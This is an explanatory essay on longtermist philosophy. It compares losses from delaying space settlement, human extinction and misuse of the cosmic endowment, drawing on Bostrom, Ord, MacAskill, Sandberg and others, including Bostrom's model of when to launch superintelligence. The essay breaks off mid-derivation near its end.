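# Misusing cosmic resources compared with delaying expansion or going extinct

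## The resources at stake and three ways of losing their value

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it is unused today. Philosophers who think about the very long-term future disagree over which of three ways of losing its value should worry us most: humanity might start using it late, die out first, or survive and acquire the resources but use them poorly. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) compared delay with extinction and concluded that extinction matters far more. William MacAskill (2025) focused on poor use in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse. He argued that a future could look wonderful to the people in it and still miss most of the value that was possible.

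Resources matter in this debate because of what they can support, above all lives worth living. The link between resources and value is tightest on the total view, which holds that the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Bostrom points out that someone who values friendship, character or beauty will also count unused stars as a loss, so long as they don't discount one person's good because many others already exist, or because it comes late.

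### How much there is

The expansion of space is accelerating, so a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region such a signal can still reach the "affectable universe". It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, measured by the galaxies' current positions. It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so 10²² is a reasonable working figure. The galaxy count comes from multiplying the sphere's volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube a million light-years on a side. That gives 17.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. Less than 5% of the galaxies now in view lie inside the sphere.

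These figures are upper limits, and the true endowment could be much smaller. The distance a ship can reach is proportional to its average speed, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so travel at a tenth of light speed reaches a thousandth of the matter. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of that matter and may be impossible to use. More energy might be available than stars give off, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can radiate 5.7% of its mass as light. Bostrom adds that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled parts of it first.

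The cosmology could also be wrong. The figure of 16.5 billion light-years depends on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements fit that assumption to within about 10%, but they don't rule out the alternatives. In some, the number of reachable galaxies has no limit. In another, expanding space eventually tears apart even atoms, leaving a civilization much less time. But much of the argument about delay, extinction and misuse concerns shares of the total, whatever its size.

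The argument that settlement is physically possible depends on machines that copy themselves. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) describes a probe that carries a replicator of perhaps 30 grams to another galaxy, where it builds copies from local rock and sends them to the surrounding stars. A swarm of solar collectors, built by taking the planet Mercury apart, powers the launches. Sending probes to every galaxy within range takes about six hours of the Sun's energy. With a 500-ton replicator, the worst case is 11,400 years of the Sun's energy, which is still a very short time by cosmic standards. All this is extrapolation, and it assumes that people can eventually do under their own control whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

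Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and that probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach 4.13 billion. Ord's cube rule would give about 2.5 billion at half light speed, roughly twenty times as many. Most of the gap arises because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands, while the cube rule assumes that ships maintain their speed. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

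### Three histories of one civilization

Picture a civilization on a single planet that could launch its first probes five hundred years from now.

In one history, a civilization postpones its launch. Governments quarrel over who should pay, and the probes leave a thousand years late, but everything afterward goes as it would have gone anyway. The loss from delay is the value that the missing thousand years would have added, plus the value that would have existed in galaxies that moved out of range in the meantime. It excludes other effects that an actual postponement might have, such as making the civilization wiser by launch day or exposing it to another thousand years of danger.

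Suppose instead that an engineered pandemic kills everyone two centuries before the launch and nothing of moral worth takes their place, so the stars burn out unused.

Or suppose the probes leave on time, and by the time the universe is a few times its present age, the civilization's descendants hold billions of galaxies. The civilization has avoided both extinction and delay. But its founders divided the galaxies among themselves as property, their heirs leave most of them idle, and much of the rest goes to running machinery that has no experiences and produces nothing of value. This would be a triumph if success were measured by the number of galaxies held, and the inhabitants may be perfectly content. It is still misuse, in which a civilization survives but leaves resources idle or puts them to uses worth far less than the best available ones.

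A civilization that never launches at all also belongs under misuse. Its delay has no end, so the resources stay idle for good.

### Putting the losses on one scale

Comparing these histories requires a unit of value that doesn't depend on counting galaxies or people. MacAskill and Moorhouse define one using two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population goes to zero with no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. A best feasible future has a value of 1 and is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. Such a future would be exceptionally good but may still fall short of perfection.

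Any other future has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction.

Take the civilization that misuses its galaxies. Suppose someone judges that a 60–40 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that history for certain. They judge the same of a 30–70 gamble. At 10–90 they would sooner have the misused galaxies. If the two come out equally good at 20–80, the misused future is worth 0.2 on this person's view. If they also thought the late launch cost one part in a thousand of the best feasible future, and all else went as well as it could, the late history would be worth 0.999. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.)

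The scale is useful because equal steps on it count equally, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. A fall from 1 to 0.2 is therefore exactly as bad as exposing a best feasible future to an 80% chance of extinction. A score of 0.2 is startlingly low for a universe full of contented people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that it isn't intuitively obvious that most surviving futures score so low. Because the scale is defined by gambles, anyone who thinks they do has to accept the corresponding gambles. For example, someone who thinks that even a common-sense utopia, such as their free and happy society of a hundred billion people, is worth less than half must also think a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

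The scale ranks only how good outcomes and gambles are, so someone can think a gamble is better and still think it would be very wrong to impose it on everyone alive. Lives in a low-scoring future needn't be bad, and a future worth 0.2 might contain more happiness than all of history so far.

Some futures are worse than extinction, and these get negative values in a similar way. If extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *q* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *q* of a terrible one, then the terrible future is worth −*q*/(1 − *q*), which is −1 when the odds are even.

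The scale is relative to a moral view. Two people with different values will give the same future different numbers and disagree about which feasible future is best. Some views can't use the scale at all, because it requires a ranking of gambles that obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory: any two gambles can be compared, the ranking is consistent, mixing both with the same third gamble never reverses their order, and nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. A view on which some futures are incomparable, meaning neither better nor worse nor equally good, violates the first axiom. MacAskill calls comparability a very substantive assumption. A view on which no chance of bliss, however high, could make up for the slightest risk of torture violates the last. People who deny that one outcome can be impartially better than another can't use the scale either, though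 many views that reject consequentialism still rank outcomes and so can use it.

The scale also requires the best feasible future, set at 1, to be better than extinction, set at 0. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that views giving strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count early extinction as bad, and that it is unclear what person-affecting views imply about it. On person-affecting views, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. If a view ranks extinction as equal to the best feasible future, 0 and 1 mark the same point and the scale cannot be used.

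### Where misuse overlaps with existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into four classes using the concept of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

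| Class | What happens | Which loss it is |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Extinction, unless a worthy successor carries on |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance after a collapse without recovery | Misuse, since the resources stay idle |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed | Misuse |
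| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them | Extinction or misuse, depending on whether anyone survives |

A good deal of misuse is therefore already existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The heirs in the example would be a case of flawed realization if they could never be dislodged and their galaxies were worth next to nothing. If the same civilization instead used its resources somewhat carelessly and ended up at 0.8, losing a fifth of the value would be an immense loss in absolute terms, but it would not drastically curtail the civilization's potential.

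Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured relative to immediate, painless extinction. She admits that "large" is vague, and that 90% would do but 50% would also be reasonable. The choice of threshold can determine whether an event counts as a catastrophe. For example, if a permanent dictatorship would cut the expected value of humanity's future from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss is 75%, which is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

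Her definition is designed to capture sudden losses, so it misses misuse that everyone should have expected. Suppose the resources were always likely to be squandered, so that the expected value of the future was only 0.1 of the best feasible value. If a future worth 0.1 then arrives, no event has removed any expected value. There has been no existential catastrophe in this sense, even though nine tenths of the best feasible value is never realized. This seems a good enough reason to give misuse its own name.

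MacAskill defines existential catastrophe more narrowly than Bostrom does. In *Better Futures*, it means a near-total loss of value this century. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. A future worth 0.1 therefore counts as survival that went poorly, whereas Bostrom might well call it a flawed realization. This difference matters when comparing their views, especially on Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes.

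The clearest way to divide the three losses is by what happens to the civilization, with the size of the loss measured separately. Extinction is the end of Earth-originating intelligent life with no worthy successor. Misuse is any future in which that life survives but achieves far less than it could have, whether or not the shortfall is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. Delay is a late start to expansion with no other change. Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and misuse that is severe and irreversible.

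### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

The term "astronomical waste" is also ambiguous. Bostrom coined it for the good that goes unrealized while the settlement of space is delayed, which he estimated in potential lives lost per second. Many writers now use it for the loss from extinction, or from an expansion that goes wrong. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, collects examples, including Carl Shulman's 2012 reference to the astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this newer sense.

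The drift is easy to understand, since both losses include the same unlived lives, but it reverses Bostrom's argument. He introduced the waste from delay to show that, although this waste is huge, the risk of never settling space outweighs it.

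## What each year of delay costs

### Bostrom's count of unlived lives

Bostrom estimated the waste from delay for one small part of the cosmic endowment, the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters around the Milky Way. An earlier estimate put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but it assumed that a civilization could make good use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he started from the number of stars instead.

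The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ of them. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might build a planet-sized computer powered by each star and get 10⁴² operations per second from it. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a mind's surroundings in convincing detail adds little to that. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

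If a life lasts about a century, each century without these computers means 10³⁸ unlived lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He also gives an estimate that doesn't involve computers. If 10¹⁰ flesh-and-blood people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

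Most of these inputs are guesses. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from an unpublished manuscript about computers built around stars, and it depends on machines that nobody has built. The brain figure is one of several estimates, some of them lower. The boldest assumption is that a simulated mind would have experiences and so would count as a person living a life. The biological version avoids that assumption and gives a result smaller by a factor of 10¹⁵, though its figure of ten billion people per star is also a guess. Both versions assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since most people believe that typical lives today are worth living.

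Bostrom argues that the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. Although a gap of fifteen orders of magnitude would make most estimates useless, he is right for his purposes, because the next step cancels the numbers out.

### Why the share is so small

If a fully settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years, starting one year late would lose a billionth of the total, whether a year's value is 10²³ lives or 10³⁸. Starting ten million years late would lose 1%.

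Lowering the probability of survival by one percentage point also loses 1% of the value of a certain, prompt settlement. This gives Bostrom's best-known figure, that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If survival is uncertain, the acceptable delay is longer, because delay reduces value only if humanity survives. At even odds of survival, one percentage point is worth a delay of about 20 million years.

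How much delay a percentage point of existential risk is worth depends on how long civilization would last after settlement. Bostrom uses the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years. If civilization would last only a million years, a percentage point would be worth about 10,000 years of delay. If it would last only ten thousand years, the equivalent delay is about a century. Even that is longer than most delays anyone could cause or prevent today, which Bostrom puts at years or decades, so his ranking of risk above delay would hold if civilization lasted for far less time than he assumed.

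The calculation also assumes that value arrives at a steady rate and that starting later doesn't also postpone the end. It weights all lives equally, giving no extra weight to people now alive who would die during the delay.

### What is lost in a year

A billion years is a round number. Astronomy allows a more direct estimate, which has to count the galaxies that pass out of reach separately from the starlight that goes unused.

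The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. A light signal that leaves a year late misses the distance it would have covered in that first year, which is one light-year at the present scale of space. From then on it covers the same distances as the earlier signal would have. The radius therefore shrinks by about one light-year per year. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of radius lost:

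3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. It amounts to about three galaxies a year on average, or, if the region holds 10²² stars, nearly 60,000 stars every second. (The galaxies don't leave one by one. Gravity holds them together in groups and clusters, and a whole group goes at once.)

Ord works out the loss for longer delays:

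| Length of delay | Number lost, out of 20 billion galaxies | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 4 million | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | About 40 million | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | About 400 million | 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 4 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 16 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 in the Local Group, the Milky Way's own group | Nearly 100% |

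The share of reachable galaxies lost to each year of delay is nearly the same for ships that travel at any steady speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. A slower ship can reach a smaller sphere, but that sphere shrinks in the same proportion. Counting galaxies alone, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point makes up for about 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure. If value rises faster than resources, losing 1% of the galaxies would mean losing more than 1% of the value. If the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating, galaxies never pass out of reach and this part of the loss disappears.

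The loss from wasted starlight depends on what else a civilization can use as fuel. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. If starlight is the only usable energy, each year of delay wastes about one ten-billionth of such a star's lifetime output, a little over half the yearly loss from receding galaxies. The share is larger for heavy stars, which burn out sooner, and much smaller for the smallest red dwarfs, which last for trillions of years.

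But *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. A civilization that got the full 5.7% from black holes would lose little by wasting the starlight. For a Sun-like star, a year of wasted light would be about one part in a trillion of the energy the star could supply, roughly 150 times less than the share lost each year with receding galaxies.

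Far more starlight goes unused during travel than during any plausible delay. Even at light speed, it takes 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99% of them.

With so little lost each year, a delay needs to achieve very little to pay for itself. Ord's examples are an improvement of one part in 5 billion in the speed of the ships, in the chance of surviving until launch, or in the quality of what the civilization does in each galaxy. Any one of these would justify waiting a year. (For speed, a third of that would do, because of the cube rule.)

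Actual improvements in speed could be much larger. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at half the speed of light, could brake with fission rockets and reach 116 million galaxies. Probes launched at 80% of light speed would need fusion rockets to brake, but they would reach 762 million. A civilization that waited a hundred million years for fusion rockets would lose about 2% of these galaxies and still reach more than six times as many as if it had left at once with fission. Even Armstrong and Sandberg's worst-case launch time of 11,400 years would lose only about two millionths of the endowment.

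Better routes can also extend a probe's reach. According to *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a probe launched at half light speed travels 86% farther if it stops every billion years to get back up to speed, so it can reach more than six times the volume. A ship that leaves later can even arrive first. Over a billion light-years, traveling about one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year later, at least for ships traveling close to light speed.

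Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice*. The three galaxies lost each year are a small fraction of those we could reach, and that fraction, rather than the number of galaxies, should be compared with any change in the odds of reaching them at all.

### Whether the end moves too

Bostrom counts each year of delay as the loss of a full year of a settled supercluster, while the astronomical estimate counts only the matter and energy lost during that year. Which estimate to use depends on what eventually ends the civilization.

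In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, the height is the value realized at each moment, and the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left, while a year's delay shifts it a year to the right and fills the gap with another year at today's level.

Suppose first that an outside event fixes the end date, as when a sun burns out. The delay adds a year at today's level but pushes the final year off the end. Write *v*₀ for the value per year today, *v*τ for the value per year at the end, and *δt* for the length of the delay. The loss is approximately

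(*v*τ − *v*₀) × *δt*.

If a year today is worth 1 unit and the final year would have been worth 1,000, a one-year delay costs 999.

Now suppose that the end results from something the civilization itself does on reaching a certain stage. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, discusses this possibility, and the Forethought edition of the essay has a simple example: a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to obtain, which leads to extinction soon after its discovery. In that case a delay postpones the discovery and the extinction along with everything else. Humanity gets an extra year at today's level and loses nothing at the other end, so the delay is a gain of *v*₀ × *δt*, or 1 unit in the example. (If life today were bad on balance, it would be a loss.)

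Neither formula includes the length of the future. With a fixed end date, the one-year delay reduces the total by 999 units whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, as long as the final level is the same. The share lost therefore shrinks as the future gets longer.

Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives per second is the rate once settlement is complete. A late start loses that much only if the civilization can't make up the time afterward, as in a universe that eventually tears itself apart on a fixed date. A civilization that stops because it has used up its fuel can finish later if it starts later. It then loses only the fuel that burned off and the galaxies that receded while it waited, which is a few parts in ten billion per year if starlight is its only fuel.

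Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to say which case applies, and concludes that this undermines the usual argument for speeding up all kinds of progress. He suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. The same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that delay reduces the value of the future.

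In the second case, an extra year before launch is also an extra year in which an asteroid could strike. Ord notes that progress could be valuable after all if it let humanity skip a year of danger. If the extra year carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss from that risk would be over 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies lost in the same year. Delay cost in the strict sense excludes this risk, but anyone deciding whether to wait would have to include it.

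Moving slowly also differs from starting late, because the delay keeps growing. If civilization took 101 years to do what it could have done in 100, and 1,010 years to do what it could have done in 1,000, its delay would grow from one year to ten. If the end date is fixed, the loss from such a slowdown does grow with the length of the future, provided that the final years are better than average.

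If Ord is right that many breakthroughs would have come anyway, setbacks have this lasting effect less often than it may seem. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so losing any one of those beginnings would probably have delayed its benefits without permanently slowing progress. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, which scholars still debate.

### Waiting for a colder universe

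All of this assumes that a joule of energy is as useful now as it will be later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that it will be far more useful for computation later.

The argument begins with Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. At half the temperature, the same energy erases twice as many bits. Computers can in theory avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but they still have to erase some bits to correct errors.

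The faint radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will level off at roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization that saved its energy until then could do 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. The mass of the Earth alone could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today. They call this strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason why we see no aliens.

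The full multiplier is probably unattainable. At 10⁻³⁰ degrees, even a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues regard 10⁻⁸ degrees as more realistic. Space will be that cold in around 270 billion years, when the gain would be a factor of a few hundred million. Ord adds that hardware may never work reliably near the lowest temperatures.

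Even if the argument is right, it doesn't favor a late launch, because the sleeping civilization expands and collects its raw materials before it sleeps. If it slept first and launched afterward, nearly every galaxy would be out of reach.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the case for waiting to use the resources. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that a computer has to dump its entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. Today's universe has many other places to put it.

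If a civilization controls a hot body and a cold one, it can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to erase bits, with the entropy going into the colder body. This works until the two reach the same temperature. The total number of bits erased depends on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of space. One bit of order can erase one bit of error, whether it is used now or in a trillion years.

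On this account, sleeping helps only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has run it all down to a uniform temperature. The background radiation is then the only cold thing left, and the number of further erasures the civilization can make grows as space cools. Bennett and colleagues accept this but warn that their model leaves out features of the real universe, such as the thinning of the radiation, that could overturn both sides' conclusions.

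Their objection seems right about the universe as it is now, with its hot stars and cold planets. It removes the reward for leaving resources unused, though waiting still does little harm if the resources are safely stored, because stored order keeps its value. Stars that nobody controls, however, keep turning order into waste heat. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can. Even cold, inert matter could form the walls of vast containers that trap some of the background radiation, giving the civilization another place to put its entropy.

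## Reasons to count delay more heavily

Losing one part in five billion per year seems trivial if it doesn't matter who enjoys the resources or when. Many people think it does matter. Even a short delay can be a serious loss to someone who cares mainly about people alive today or gives less weight to the future. If civilization is in danger while it waits, people who hold neither view also have a reason to hurry.

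### People who would die waiting

The 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay in Bostrom's 2003 paper are lives that would never begin. In the final part, Bostrom asks what follows for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who doesn't count those unlived lives as a loss. Such a utilitarian would mainly consider people who already exist, because almost any choice big enough to shape the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who will be born.

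How bad extinction is for people alive now depends on whether any of them could live to see space settled. If none could, sudden extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from the average life. Bostrom puts this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but it would no longer outweigh every other concern.

Medicine might learn to halt aging soon enough for some people now alive. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how badly technological forecasts have done. Those people could gain enormously. More money does little for people who are already rich, but future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it is far from clear that these would lose their value as people got more of them. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million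 good years in expectation.

The person-affecting utilitarian then wants both humanity and the people now alive to survive, and these goals can conflict. Bostrom says a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If the survivors would enjoy vastly longer lives, present people lose about 0.8% of what they could have had for each year of delay. That is some 40 million times the share of galaxies that recede beyond reach in the same year. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a little over a year of delay, rather than ten million years.

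### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies this trade-off for delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that superintelligence could produce medicine that ends aging, but that it might kill everyone at launch. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

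(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%.

If safety research can reduce the risk, that is a reason to wait. Bostrom supposes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life. That loss also comes to about two percentage points, so waiting longer would gain nothing.

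The best waiting time changes with the speed of safety research and with how people value later years. These are Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | All years count equally | Later years discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 3%, but life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
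| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

When all years count equally, very slow and very fast research both favor an early launch, because slow research makes waiting pointless and fast research is soon finished. If people also value each extra year less the more years they have, the 6.7-year wait becomes 8.4 years.

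In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up for a while once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

One simplification makes waiting look costlier than it is. The model has one person in 40 dying every year, about three times the actual rate. A population with an average of 40 years left doesn't lose a fortieth of its members each year, because most of the people who die soon are old. Putting the actual rate into the same formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. (The death rate would rise somewhat as today's population aged, so this overshoots a little.)

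Bostrom writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret or military programs. He leaves the impersonal analysis, which would count future generations, for later work. In replies on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing.

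### Objections to the gamble

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader imagined a deal that kills 97% of people now so that the other 3% could have 1,400 years of life. The expected life-years are the same as in a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, so the two are equally good in the simple model. The reader argues that nearly everybody would find the deal monstrous, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch is worse, because the deal leaves survivors who could rebuild.

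Bostrom replied that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. He also suggested that killing people might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes were the same, and that egalitarians would object to the deal because it would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. These points are reasonable, but the model includes none of them. If they matter, life expectancy alone can't determine whether to launch. The objection also applies at lower risks, because a launch at 19% risk has the same expected death toll as killing nearly one person in five for certain.

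The same reader tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for present people is about eight months away, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. If they gave up 10% of that for the sake of people who might live later, they could wait 11 years and expect 1,008 years. The extra wait would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%. By Bostrom's 2003 exchange rate between risk and delay, a total utilitarian would accept over a hundred million years of delay for that reduction. Because such a modest sacrifice is enough to remove the case for rushing, the results support speed only weakly unless future people count for almost nothing.

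Others objected that the benefits of haste go mainly to the old. One reader said the paper took the perspective of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. Bostrom accepts that interests differ, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years. This understates the gap, because a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying in the next decade is far below the average over a lifetime.

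Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for an early launch, since people close to death are among the worst off. This case weakens if what matters is that everybody gets a normal lifespan of about 70 years, because the old have already had theirs and a failed launch would take it from the young. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that extra years seem less valuable at 80 mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which the new medicine would remove.

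The young might also live longer without superintelligence, if aging can be slowed by other means. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. He estimates that if aging slowed by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer technology with a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face over ten years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, objects to the whole exercise in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown the recommendation when challenged. Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents existing people, many of whom care about future generations. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's paper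 doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He argued that a patient may have the final say about surgery and still want somebody to work out the risks, and that the same kind of analysis is useful for AI, whoever ought to decide. He granted that people might quote the paper misleadingly. His reply defends doing the calculation but doesn't answer Häggström's point about preferences. If existing people want humanity to continue, they would lose more from extinction than their own remaining years. Even a person-affecting view can count that loss, but Bostrom's model leaves it out.

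### Discounting the future

Delay also counts for more if we give things less weight the later they come. Philosophers and economists call this pure time preference when lateness is the only reason for the lower weight.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the value of something that happens *t* years from now is divided by 1.01ᵗ. Delaying an entire settled future by one year therefore cuts its present value by about 1%. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth only about as much as avoiding one year of delay.

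But the same rate makes the settled future almost worthless. Suppose a civilization could start running Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century just 10,000 years from now and continue forever. Since 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³, all those lives together would be worth about a hundred-thousandth of one life today. Settling the supercluster would take millions of years, even at close to the speed of light. Anyone who applies such a rate consistently has a reason to speed up benefits that could arrive in the next century or two, but almost no reason to care about settling galaxies. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusions would survive some discounting, but over these timescales that is true only if the rate is tiny or falls toward zero.

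Discounting future years of life can favor either delay or speed. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a 3% annual discount rate reduces the 1,400 years people could expect to live after a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years they would be risking to about 18. The highest risk worth taking then falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra life comes late, whereas a failed launch kills people immediately. If life after launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting favors launching sooner, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement.

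Utilitarians commonly reject pure time preference when they evaluate moral goods, on the grounds that the date of a death doesn't make it any less bad for the person who dies. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone in 1026 would have valued preventing one death that year more than preventing 20,000 deaths today. Bostrom notes, however, that utilitarians may have to compromise on strictly rejecting time preference if our actions might affect infinitely many people.

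None of this rules out discounting for other reasons. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) starts from the economist Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model, in which the chance of dying is enough to make people discount the future at a steady rate. The risk of extinction has the same effect. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting another thousand years would be about 37%, so the expected value of a benefit due then would be about 37% of its full value. Someone who thinks lives matter equally whenever they are lived can accept this discount, because it reflects the risk of extinction and would shrink if the world became safer.

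### Danger that builds up during the wait

Ongoing danger can also give people who care about the whole future a reason against delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the background risk that civilization faces every year, from sources such as pandemics or war, with the one-off risk of introducing superintelligence. If the introduction went well, superintelligence might remove the background risk. Waiting reduces the one-off risk but prolongs exposure to the background risk.

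As Bostrom summarizes Binder's result, the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. To see why, let *h* be the background risk per year and *p*(*t*) the chance that a launch at time *t* ends in catastrophe. The chance of surviving both is

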